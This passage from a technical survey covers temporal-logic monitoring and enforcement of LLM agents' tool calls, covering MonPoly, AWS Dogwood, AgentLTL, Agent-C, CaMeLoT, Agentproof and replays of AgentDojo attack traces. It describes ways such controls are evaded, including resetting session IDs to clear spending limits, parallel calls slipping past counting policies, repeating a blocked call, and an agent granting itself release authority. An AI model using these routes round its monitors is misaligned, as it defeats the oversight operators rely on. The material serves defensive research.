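All five example rules meet these conditions, as long as the operator uses the past-time formula for R5. MonPoly would reject R5's future-time formula because it contains a weak until with no time limit. It would also reject `G ∀r (export(r) → F notify(r))`, because the `F` has no time limit.

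Suppose the log also recorded the approver m, and the operator changed the last part of R1's violation formula to `¬O{≤24 h} approve(m, p, a)`. MonPoly would reject the formula because m doesn't occur in `pay(p, a)`. To report payment B, it would have to list everyone who hadn't approved it. The 2017 tool paper by Basin and colleagues describes the same mistake in a rule that a manager must approve each published report. The operator can fix R1 by writing `¬O{≤24 h} ∃m approve(m, p, a)`, which means that nobody approved the payment in time.

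MonPoly automatically rewrites some formulas into a form it accepts. If it can't, it reports which part of the formula caused the rejection. A version of the 2008 algorithm represents infinite tables as automata and doesn't need the restrictions on negation, but it is much slower.

For a future window such as R2's, how long MonPoly waits depends only on the window. The agent notifies the data officer about record 7 at 03:40, but MonPoly can't finish evaluating the 03:00 export until it reads an event after 04:00, and the next one is at 05:00. If the operator combined R1 and R2 into one formula, R1's verdicts would also have to wait for R2's window. Monitoring each rule separately avoids this.

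### Memory on long runs

An agent might receive 10,000 approvals a day, each for a different payment. With R1's 24-hour window, the stored table has about 10,000 rows however long the agent runs. Without a window, approvals never expire, so the table has 300,000 rows after 30 days and 3.65 million after a year. At 100 bytes per row, the table takes 1 megabyte with the window and 365 megabytes after a year without it. A server can hold either table, but an operator may have dozens of such rules and many agents.

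In a 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues prove a limit on this growth. If only a limited number of consecutive events can share a time stamp, the number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in the number of distinct values that have appeared in the log. A longer run raises this limit only if it adds new values. The table for a rule about 500 employees therefore stops growing once every employee has appeared. For a rule about payments, the limit keeps rising because each new payment adds a new value.

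A rule can also limit how much the monitor stores by specifying when an old event stops mattering. The formula `¬pay(p, a) S approve(p, a)` has no time window, but its table loses a row as soon as the agent makes the approved payment, so it holds only unused approvals. The table stays small if the agent eventually makes almost all approved payments, though approvals that are never used still accumulate.

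### Totals

Checking a spending limit requires adding up amounts. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends MFOTL with operators for this, modelled on those in the database language SQL. In an example from the MonPoly tool paper, no customer may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars within 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 dollars on day 10 and the same amount again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 11,000 dollars in total, but his two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so he stays within the limit.

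A table can't contain the same row twice, so Alice's two withdrawals would become one row and her total would be 6,000 dollars. The formula includes the position of each withdrawal, written `tp(i)`, to distinguish them. An auditor should check for this in any rule about totals, because a formula without it can miss repeated payments of the same amount.

### Dogwood

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents' tool calls, in the summer of 2026. Dogwood's temporal operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of MFOTL, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. AWS also uses Dogwood in Bedrock AgentCore, its commercial service for running agents, where a gateway sits between the agent and its tools and a policy engine accepts or rejects each call.

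Dogwood extends Cedar, which evaluates each request without any history. It keeps Cedar's `permit` and `forbid` rules, the precedence of `forbid` over `permit`, and denial by default. Dogwood's interpreter checks each temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an additional fact about the request.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for each of the main operators:

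| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | `O` with a time window | Transfer money only to an account that the agent looked up in the last hour |
| `since within` | `S` with a time window | Make only one transfer per approval |
| `count` | Number of matching events | Refuse the fourth transfer within five minutes |
| `sum` | Total of a field over matching events | Refuse a transfer that brings the five-minute total to 3,000 |

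A policy from AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares after an approval. The table shortens the names of the actions.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit (principal, action == "SellShares", resource)` | Any caller may sell shares if the following condition holds |
| `when temporal {` | The condition depends on earlier events |
| `formerly within 1h` | A matching event occurred in the last hour |
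| `"ApproveSale"::response {` | The event is the response to a completed approval call |
| `eventResource: resource,` | It concerns the same resource as the current request |
| `input.stock: context.input.stock,` | It names the same stock |
| `input.shares: context.input.shares,` | It names the same number of shares |
| `output.approved: true` | The answer was yes |

This is R1 with shares instead of payments and no minimum amount. Matching the stock and the number of shares serves the same purpose as the variables p and a. The policy prevents unapproved sales only because actions are denied by default. If another rule permitted `SellShares` unconditionally, the agent could sell without approval, so an auditor has to read all the permit rules together.

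An operator could express R1 with one permit rule for payments up to 1,000 euros and another for larger payments that have a matching approval from the last 24 hours. The approval would have to be a recorded call in the same session, so the engine could not match one that a human gave by email.

R4 is harder because AWS limits every window to 24 hours, and the example ticket stays open for 28. A rule using `since within 24h` would refuse a permitted read at 27:00, because the event that opened the ticket would fall outside the window. Dogwood can't yet express R2 and R3, which require something to happen later. InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen among the planned additions.

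Parallel calls can also get past a policy that counts only responses. In an AWS example that InfoQ describes, an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once, under a limit of 5,000. If the policy adds up responses, it allows all three because none has arrived yet. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third. The one-transfer-per-approval policy seems to have the same weakness, because it treats an approval as used only when the response to a transfer arrives. Two transfers sent together could therefore both rely on the same approval. Matching requests instead wouldn't help, because the current request would also match and block itself.

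### When the work spans several sessions

AgentCore evaluates a temporal policy only on events from the current session. The caller chooses a session ID and sends it with each request, and a new ID starts an empty history. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions.

Losing the history makes permit rules too strict and forbid rules too lenient. Suppose a human approves a payment at 20:00 and the agent makes it at 26:00, in a new session. R1 allows this payment, but a permit rule that requires the approval blocks it because the new session has no record of one. This mistake is inconvenient but safe. A forbid rule that limits spending to 5,000 euros a day doesn't count payments from the earlier session, so the agent can spend another 5,000 euros. AWS warns that such limits don't protect against a caller who controls the session ID.

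For an agent whose work spans many sessions, the operator could use trusted software to assign one ID to the whole job, so the agent can't reset its own limits. The 24-hour maximum would still apply, and any change to the temporal policies would still erase the history. Monthly budgets and week-long approvals need a record outside the session, such as a database that the payment tool itself checks.

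These restrictions apply to the managed service, and the open-source release has different ones. InfoQ reports that AWS intends its interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production use. Anyone who builds a production system on Dogwood has to supply trustworthy time stamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep customers' histories separate. AgentCore supplies the session history, but the operator has to accept its windows and quotas, including a maximum of three temporal operators per policy and 25 temporal policies per engine.

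The languages may also differ in the operators they offer. The open-source operators include `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values. AWS warns in its guide to the managed service that `count` counts events, so it can't establish that two different people approved something.

In both versions, temporal conditions don't support the automated analysis available for Cedar policies, and the time to evaluate a temporal condition can depend on the length of the event log.

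### Chains of any length

Suppose the operator forbids sending customer data outside the company, and the log records which file the agent exports a customer record to. A formula can easily detect that the agent has emailed the exported file. If the agent copies the file first and emails the copy, the formula also needs the condition that there is a file g such that the agent exported the record to g and later copied g to the emailed file. Each further copy needs another "there is", so a formula written for three copies misses a chain of four. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to monitors based on event histories. They instead attach labels to files, and the labels follow the data through any number of copies.

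The missing operation is transitive closure, which turns "copied directly to" into "copied to, through any number of steps". *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal argument about a similar problem. The simulated agent arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. The computer systems form a graph, with a link from one system to another whenever a channel between them is open. A record must not be on a forbidden system, or on any system from which a sequence of open channels leads to a forbidden one.

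They show that no single MFOTL formula expresses this rule correctly for graphs of every size. First-order logic can't define reachability over all finite graphs. MFOTL adds operators that refer to other points in time, but these don't help to define reachability through a chain of channels that are all open at the same moment.

How much this result matters in practice depends on how much the operator knows in advance. Kekatos and colleagues concede that for a fixed, known graph, a formula can simply list all the paths. Such a formula becomes wrong when the agent opens a new channel. A more general formula can use the current channels at each event and stay correct, but only up to a maximum number of systems that someone must choose beforehand. This is probably enough for an agent with access to a dozen known systems, but an agent that can create files freely has no obvious maximum.

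The result also doesn't apply to logics with recursion. The retrospective by Basin and colleagues covers monitors that accept recursive definitions, including the formally verified VeriMon. An operator could define a file as tainted if the agent exported a record into it or copied it from a file already tainted. In these monitors, a recursive definition may refer only to earlier events. This works well for copying, because each copy in a chain happens after the one before, but less well for channels that are all open at once.

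Kekatos and colleagues leave the temporal formulas unchanged and add a separate monitor that searches the current graph. A third monitor checks text for sensitive content. The system uses the most serious of the three verdicts and records which monitors produced it.

The temporal monitor handles the equivalent of R1. In one test attack, the agent had authority to release one casualty's record and used that authority to release another's, and only the temporal monitor caught this. MonPoly, running the same temporal rules, found violations at the same six of 32 time points as the researchers' own monitor. DejaVu, which received the rules without their time windows, found five of the six, missing the case in which the agent had every clearance but had taken too long.

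The medical test included nine attacks. With any one monitor, seven of them succeeded, and with the best pair, three did. None succeeded when the system used all three monitors and blocked suspected violations, and it didn't block any of the nine harmless runs. Nine attacks are too few to show that the true success rate is near zero, and the researchers designed them to test their own rules. The combined system also made no mistakes in 400 randomly varied runs based on the same types of scenario.

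The researchers also found that the agent could call the tool that grants release authority. It granted itself permission and so satisfied the temporal rule. They fixed this by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any that the agent issued. The formula for R1 has the same gap, because `approve(p, a)` doesn't identify the approver. With the approver m in the log and a list of people entitled to approve payments, the condition would become:

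`O{≤24 h} ∃m (approve(m, p, a) ∧ entitled(m))`

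## Blocking forbidden actions and securing required ones

A monitor that only reports would flag payment B at 26:00, after the money has left the account. A monitor placed between the agent and the payment service, like Dogwood's gateway, can check the call first and refuse it. Using the verdict to block, change or add actions is called enforcement. It works for R1 but only partly for R2, and research since 2000 explains why.

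### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and can only stop it. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violating run has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant. To enforce a rule, the monitor has to stop each violating run after some finite prefix. It would also stop every other run that starts with that prefix, because it has no further information to tell them apart. If it must also leave compliant runs alone, then all the runs with that prefix must violate the rule.

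R1 meets this condition, so the monitor can stop the agent just before it pays B. The rule `G (export → F notify)` doesn't meet it, because an agent that has exported a record could still send the notification, and stopping the agent would prevent it from doing so.

Halting can't enforce every safety property, which is consistent with Schneider's result. R2 is a safety property because of its 60-minute limit, but stopping the agent at 05:59 would leave record 9 exported and the data officer uninformed. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explain such cases by distinguishing actions that a monitor controls from actions that it only observes. The monitor can prevent a controllable action, such as a payment that goes through its gateway, but it can't prevent the clock from advancing. Roughly, halting can enforce a rule only if the step that completes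 a violation is always controllable, and for R2 that step is the end of the hour.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor, called an edit automaton, that can also suppress a single action while letting the program continue, or insert an action of its own. Suppression suits tool calls well, because the agent receives an error message and can try something else. At 26:00 the agent could respond to the refusal by asking a human to approve payment B. If the monitor had stopped the whole run, the ticket would have stayed open with nobody working on it.

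An edit automaton can also enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For `G (export → F notify)`, it would hold back the export until the agent proposed a notification, then carry out both. If the agent never proposed one, the export would never happen, and the rule would still hold.

This method is awkward for LLM agents, which usually read the result of one call before choosing the next. A monitor that holds back the export has no result to return, and a made-up result would mislead the agent. The operator can get the same effect by replacing the export tool with one that exports the record and notifies the data officer in a single call.

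Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022) extended enforcement to rules with data and time windows in *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. They divide events into those the monitor can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. For the five example rules, the division might look like this:

| Rule | What completes a violation | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
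| R1 | The agent pays without approval | Suppress the payment |
| R2 | An hour passes without a notification | Cause a notification |
| R3 | Two hours pass without a report | Cause a report, or suppress the payment that would require one |
| R4 | The agent reads a record after the ticket closes | Suppress the read |
| R5 | Logging stops before the ticket closes | Suppress the agent's attempts to switch it off, but only observe a crash |

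The division depends on how the operator has set up the system. If the agent can also pay through a web browser that bypasses the gateway, the monitor can't suppress those payments.

The operator also has to decide which events the monitor should be able to cause. The formula for R1 is true if the monitor suppresses payment B. It is also true if the monitor adds `approve(B, 2400)` at the same position, because `O` includes the current event. An enforcement tool that could cause approvals might therefore itself approve the payment to satisfy R1. To prevent this, the operator must classify approvals as events that the monitor can only observe.

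### Three remedies for a pending duty

At 05:59 the agent still has to send the notification about record 9. The monitor can remind the agent, but it can't ensure that the language model generates the call on its own. If the monitor controlled the model's output, it could force the model to produce the text of the call, but then the monitor would in effect be writing the notification. That leaves three remedies.

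The monitor can withhold other actions until the agent has done its duty. This turns the obligation into a prohibition. If `other` stands for any call that the agent doesn't need for a duty, the rule is:

`G ∀r (other → ¬Y (¬notify(r) S export(r)))`

The agent may not make such a call if, at the previous event, it still owed a notification about some record. This is a safety property, and the monitor controls the calls that would violate it.

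However, withholding has no effect on an idle agent. The example agent makes no calls between 05:00 and 06:30, so the monitor would have had nothing to refuse and the notification would have been just as late. The list of exempt calls also needs care, as Méry and Merz's password example shows. If the agent owed a notification under R2 and a report under R3, a ban on everything except notifications could make it miss the deadline for the report.

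The monitor can also send the notice itself, for example at 05:55. This is the only remedy that secures R2 without relying on the agent or a person to cooperate, although the notification tool still has to work. The monitor needs a clock for this, because a monitor that reacts only to events would do nothing until 06:30. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) describes an enforcer that can act between the system's events.

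The monitor can fill in a notice about record 9 from the log, but it can't explain in a report why the agent paid B. The log should record who sent each notice, because `notify(9)` is true whoever sends it, and an auditor might otherwise conclude that the agent had met its duty. Mistakes in the formula also do more harm when the monitor can send messages, because it will send wrong ones.

The monitor can also escalate to a person, who can send the notice, waive it or find out why the agent hasn't acted. This suits duties that require judgement, such as the report in R3, but it doesn't guarantee that the duty is met, since the person may not respond before the deadline. For R2, the best arrangement is probably for the monitor to remind the agent at 05:30, send the notice itself at 05:55 if the agent hasn't, and alert a person if sending fails.

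### AgentLTL: how seven models respond to blocked calls

Suppression helps only if the agent responds sensibly to a refusal. Elkoussy and Perez tested this in July 2026 with their system, AgentLTL. Its language includes the future operators of LTLf, "for every", and ready-made tests on tool calls. `Before(a, b)` requires the first call of tool a to come before the first call of tool b, `CalledN` compares the number of calls with a limit, and `InOrder` requires a sequence of calls but allows others in between. `WithinSteps` sets a deadline measured in steps.

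Each constraint has a weight, and a trace receives a compliance score between 0 and 1:

`score = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints ÷ total weight of all constraints)`

If R1 to R5 had equal weights, the example run would score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, because it violates R1, R2 and R4. If R1 had weight 4 and the others weight 1, the score would be 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A second unapproved payment wouldn't lower the score further, since each violated constraint counts only once. The experiments use a weight of 4 for the overall order of calls, 3 each for the order of pairs of calls and the number of calls, 2 for the choice of branch, 1.5 for arguments taken from the prompt, and 1 for exact arguments. Exact arguments have the lowest weight because one arithmetic error can make every later argument wrong.

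Before each call, AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the prefix and checks the constraints that a prefix can violate permanently. These include a ban on the wrong branch, a maximum number of calls, and `WithinSteps` once the steps have run out. AgentLTL has to leave a constraint such as `F cite` until the run ends.

By this definition, no prefix can violate `InOrder`, because the agent could always make the whole sequence of calls later. Yet AgentLTL intervened 62,811 times over constraints of this type, so the software presumably applies a stricter test than the published definition.

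Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on 12 types of task, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. Under block-and-warn, it refused a violating call with a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under soft-block, there was no such override, and the run ended after three violations of the same constraint. The average compliance scores were:

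| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the two with the highest baseline scores. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi. Soft-block was the best setting for Qwen3.5. The average scores across all seven models are 0.76 for the baseline, 0.85 for block-and-warn and 0.75 for soft-block. Ending a run early lowers the agent's score because it never makes the remaining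 required calls.

Despite these results, block-and-warn isn't a good way to enforce R1, because the agent could pay B by making the same call twice. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, but a rule meant to stop unapproved payments shouldn't depend on that.

The gains may also be smaller in practice. Elkoussy and Perez derived each task's constraints from its correct solution, so a warning could help the agent find the right next call. An operator's rules would usually reveal much less about the solution. The tools only did arithmetic on whole numbers, so stopping a run did no damage. In real work, they warn, stopping halfway through a transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state. In the example run, stopping the agent at 05:10 over some other rule would also have kept it from sending the notification about record 9.

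The compliance score can also be used to train models. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks with a reward based half on the compliance score, a quarter on correct answers and a quarter on similarity to the reference solution. On 39 tasks of types not in the training data, average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and the share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

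The experiment covers only one model, and the mixed reward makes it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the compliance score. A trained model still breaks rules, so training can reduce how many calls a monitor has to block but can't replace the monitor.

### Agent-C: checking calls as the model writes them

Agent-C runs its solver as soon as the model has written a complete tool call. According to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the December 2025 paper on the system, the solver tests whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. If one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the text of the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

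Agent-C can't control individual tokens in models behind a web service, so a second version rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the version that controls tokens completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks within the policy, compared with 36.5 per cent for the version that prompts again.

Rules in Agent-C use predicates such as `Before` and `After`. Without its time window, R1 would be:

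`Before(pay(p1, a1), a1 > 1000, approve(p2, a2), p1 == p2 && a1 == a2)`

The language has no clock, but a rule can query the current state of a tool. In one example, Agent-C checks whether a refund would go to the customer's original payment method. An operator could add the 24-hour limit for R1 with a similar query, if the approval system can answer it.

Testing for a possible continuation also catches rule conflicts that a rewriting monitor might not detect until later. If the customer has already objected to notifications, Agent-C would block an export that requires notifying them.

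The paper proves two guarantees. First, if a trace complies with the rules, adding a tool call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant, meaning that some continuation can satisfy the rules. Second, every run that ends with the marker for a safe ending satisfies all the rules.

The second guarantee doesn't cover runs that end with an unmet obligation. After an export, the solver finds a continuation that contains the notification, so the agent may carry on with other work. If it then tries to finish without notifying anybody, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker instead of the safe one. This makes the failure visible, but the notification is still not sent. Both guarantees also assume that no other process changes the state of the tools during the run.

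The tests used customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 17 attacks in each of two domains, retail and airline. In the attacks, a simulated user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. The retail results were:

| Model | Followed the policy unguarded | Completed tasks within the policy, unguarded → Agent-C | Successful attacks, unguarded → Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
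| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every run, as expected, because Agent-C blocks any call that would break the rules it enforces. The agents also completed more tasks, which is the more informative result. When Agent-C blocks a call, the model can try again, whereas an unguarded agent that breaks the policy is counted as failing the task. The improvement was much larger for the weaker model, but it wasn't universal. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 35.8 per cent with Agent-C and 38.7 per cent with AgentSpec, a simpler rule system with which it followed the policy less often.

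Average time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B rose 44 per cent, from 333 to 480 seconds. Each solver query is limited to two minutes, and Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a possible continuation. A query that times out should therefore lead to a refusal, which is safe for R1 but could block a notification the agent is required to send.

### Checking the plan before the run

If the agent's whole plan is known in advance, a checker can examine every possible continuation and prove liveness properties that no prefix of the trace could settle. CaMeLoT does this for plans written as short programs. It builds on CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that checks individual tool calls as the plan runs.

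CaMeLoT's model of the plan includes a flag for each relevant tool that stays true once the plan has called that tool. The rules are in computation tree logic (CTL), which can refer to alternative futures. `A` means "on every path", so R2 without its deadline becomes:

`AG (export → AF notify)`

The rule is that each export must eventually lead to a notification on every path. A standard model checker searches the model for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the LLM, which revises the plan. The check then repeats until a plan passes or the LLM runs out of attempts.

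Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL rejected only one, but the researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them. In a separate comparison, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 existing CaMeL security policies before the run. The other six depended partly or entirely on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

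The run can still go wrong after the checker has proved a property of the plan. The notification call may fail, or CaMeL may block a step and end the run before the agent reaches the notification. CaMeLoT also models a loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, which allows a path that never exits. The checker can therefore prove that a notification follows a loop only if it assumes that the loop ends.

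The flags are also too coarse for R1. If a plan gets approval for payment A and then pays A and B, the "approval requested" flag is still true at payment B. CaMeLoT would need a separate flag for each payment to reject this plan, and a clock to check the 24 hours.

Many agents have no complete plan but follow a fixed workflow, in which a developer has defined the steps and the possible transitions between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these workflows as graphs from four common agent frameworks. The nodes represent tools, LLM calls, branching points and human reviews.

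One of Agentproof's checks bears directly on R1. It removes every human review from the graph and tests whether the payment tool is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path leads to a payment without human review. Passing this check shows that every path to the payment goes through a review, but not that the human approved the payment. Agentproof can also fail to recognise a review. In the LangGraph framework, it looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would miss a review step called "manager sign-off".

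Agentproof also compiles temporal rules into automata and checks them against every path in the graph. These checks cover only safety properties, even though the rules use `F`, the operator for "eventually". The rule `a -> F b` fails only if `a` happens again before `b`. A workflow that exports one record and ends without a notification therefore passes `export -> F notify`, although it would violate CaMeLoT's formula.

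One of Agentproof's sample policies, "Deploy approval", is misleading in this way. It is written as `deploy -> F approve`. A workflow that deploys software once without approval passes, and so does one that gets approval only afterwards. As with deleting files, the rule should forbid deployment unless approval has come first.

Agentproof comes closest to checking liveness by testing whether every reachable step has some path to an exit. This finds loops that an agent can't leave, but it doesn't show that the agent will leave a loop that has an exit, or that it will perform any particular duty before it exits.

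Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no way forward, and ten had no human review. The researchers had included faults on purpose, so these numbers don't measure how common such faults are in real systems. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, which is fast enough to repeat them after every change to a workflow.

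### When the agent replans

A proof about a plan or workflow covers only the version the checker examined. Xavier and colleagues note that some frameworks let agents change the workflow during a run, and that the guarantees may no longer hold unless somebody checks the new version. CaMeLoT rechecks each revised plan, but its revisions happen before the agent calls any tools.

Replanning in the middle of a run is harder to check because earlier actions affect what the new plan must and may do. Suppose the example agent exports record 9 at 05:00 and switches to a new plan at 05:20. If the new plan contains no export, it satisfies `AG (export → AF notify)` even if it never notifies anybody, so the check would miss the duty left over from the old plan. A checker that starts with an empty history can also wrongly reject a plan. If a human approved payment A under the old plan, the checker would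 reject a new plan that pays A without asking again.

A monitor that rewrites formulas during the run already stores the formula the checker needs. At 05:20, that formula contains both the outstanding notification and the general rule about future exports. The operator can set the flags for past approvals from the log and have the checker test the new plan against the formula. The checker could then confirm that the new plan contains the notification, but the runtime monitor would still have to watch the remaining 40 minutes.

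## What the trace must record

A report that payment B violated R1 means only that the trace contains no matching approval from the previous 24 hours. If a human approved the payment by telephone, the agent followed the policy, even though the verdict is correct for the trace. The monitor can also miss a violation. If the agent makes a payment through a web browser that bypasses the gateway, the trace has no event for it, so R1 holds of the trace whether or not anyone approved the payment.

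Whether a missing event hides a violation or causes a false alarm depends on its role in the rule:

| Rule | Missing event that can hide a violation | Missing event that can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A payment | An approval |
| R2 | An export | A notification |
| R3 | An unapproved payment | A report, or an approval |
| R4 | A read, or the closing of the ticket | The opening of the ticket |
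| R5 | An export, or a lapse in logging | The closing of the ticket |

R5 is hard to monitor because it is about logging itself. If the trace is the audit log, events at which `log` is false are never recorded, so every event in the trace satisfies the rule. The monitor needs a second source for this rule, such as a program that checks the audit service every minute and records the results elsewhere.

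### Capture, time, approval and origin

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy between agents and their tools, modelled on a system that their employer, Redpanda, runs in production. The proxy's guarantees depend on every relevant call passing through it. Removing a tool from the agent's list isn't enough, because the agent may still be able to call it. The proxy also has to translate each request and response completely into the terms that the policy uses. If the translation leaves out a field, no rule can refer to that field.

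Responses are harder to translate than requests. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of the 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the format of their output. For the other tools, someone has to work out how a successful payment differs from a failed one before the log can record which occurred.

Recording tool calls may not be enough either. In Redpanda's tests, four final answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had reconstructed from other information. A monitor therefore needs the agent's messages in the trace to check a rule about what the agent may tell customers.

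Time windows require clocks that agree. Suppose a human approves a payment at 00:30 and the agent makes it at 24:32, two minutes too late under R1. If the approval service's clock runs five minutes fast, the log records the approval at 00:35 and the payment passes. Millstone and colleagues say that rules about time or counts need a trustworthy, ordered history, and that the proxy should decide competing calls one at a time. This should prevent parallel transfers from together exceeding a shared limit, as they can in Dogwood. Redpanda's published prototype doesn't run such rules, so the tests don't cover them.

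An approval has to identify exactly what the human approved. In Redpanda's production system, each decision includes the approver, the policy version and a digest of the request, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the request. The prototype stores less. For example, it omits the parameters in a web address, so if a payment tool took the amount from those parameters, the stored request wouldn't show how much the human had approved.

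Some rules also depend on where a value came from. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the account number belongs to a supplier in the transaction history. In the second, it appears only in an attacker's email. Both runs use the same tools in the same order, so a monitor can distinguish them only if the trace records where the account number came from.

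### Five generic rules on recorded runs

The example comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in which Kekatos and colleagues tested how well existing agent records support temporal rules. They replayed runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge through MonPoly without running any agent.

A script first assigned each tool call to a type by looking for words in the tool's name. The types were destructive actions (such as deleting), switching off a protection, making payments, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device. Words such as "approve" and "confirm" marked a call as an approval. Each of the five rules required an approval before one type of action.

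| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The 95 per cent interval for the false alarm rate is wide, at 22.0 to 37.8 per cent, because it is based on only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks. On STAC, three other monitors flagged the same number of chains as MonPoly, which suggests that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly. But all four monitors used the same script to classify the calls, so their agreement does not show that the calls were classified correctly.

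The low R-Judge figure probably reflects the five generic rules, which ignore arguments, more than a general limit of checking traces by structure. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that R-Judge does mark such a limit, and attribute the figure to records that are unsafe because of what the text means. However, ContrAgent flagged 87.0 per cent of the same unsafe records, also without an LLM, using rules that can compare arguments with text patterns.

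### Why the rules reduced to checks on action type

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. Each run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. None of the 68 tools requests or records an approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore true at every event, and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of keywords would give the same verdicts.

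STAC's users do send several messages, but only six of the 483 chains contain an approval that the script could recognise from a tool's name. Searching the users' messages for permission in a strict sense raised the count to 39, but the permission came before the harmful step in only three chains. None of the three collections has real timestamps, so R1's 24-hour limit cannot be checked on any of them. The researchers had to write their own logs to test time windows. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one 48 hours after it, as the formula required.

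To find out whether approvals are always this rare, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, whose customer-service policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5 per cent of the runs, the user gave permission before such a change. Operators can therefore record approvals in the trace, but only if the agent's workflow lets a human respond. τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so these runs can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

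On AgentDojo's banking tasks, rules that checked only the type of action flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks, but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because the tasks routinely involve payments. On travel tasks, where agents rarely pay or send anything, the rules flagged 16.5 per cent of successful attacks and 11.1 per cent of harmless runs.

In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, a rule fired at that call, which a gateway could still have refused. In the remaining 29.9 per cent, no rule fired. The 52.4 per cent may overstate how often the monitor gives useful early warning, because the rules fire on any payment or email, and an early alarm may have been set off by a legitimate step before the attack.

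### Errors in grounding

Grounding means deciding from the recorded data whether a basic statement, such as "this event is an approval", is true at an event. The first version of the script identified approvals by searching for "ack", as in "acknowledge", which also matched "slack". It therefore labelled as approvals 595 calls that added or removed Slack users, and each of them stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. After the correction, the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent, with the monitor and formulas unchanged.

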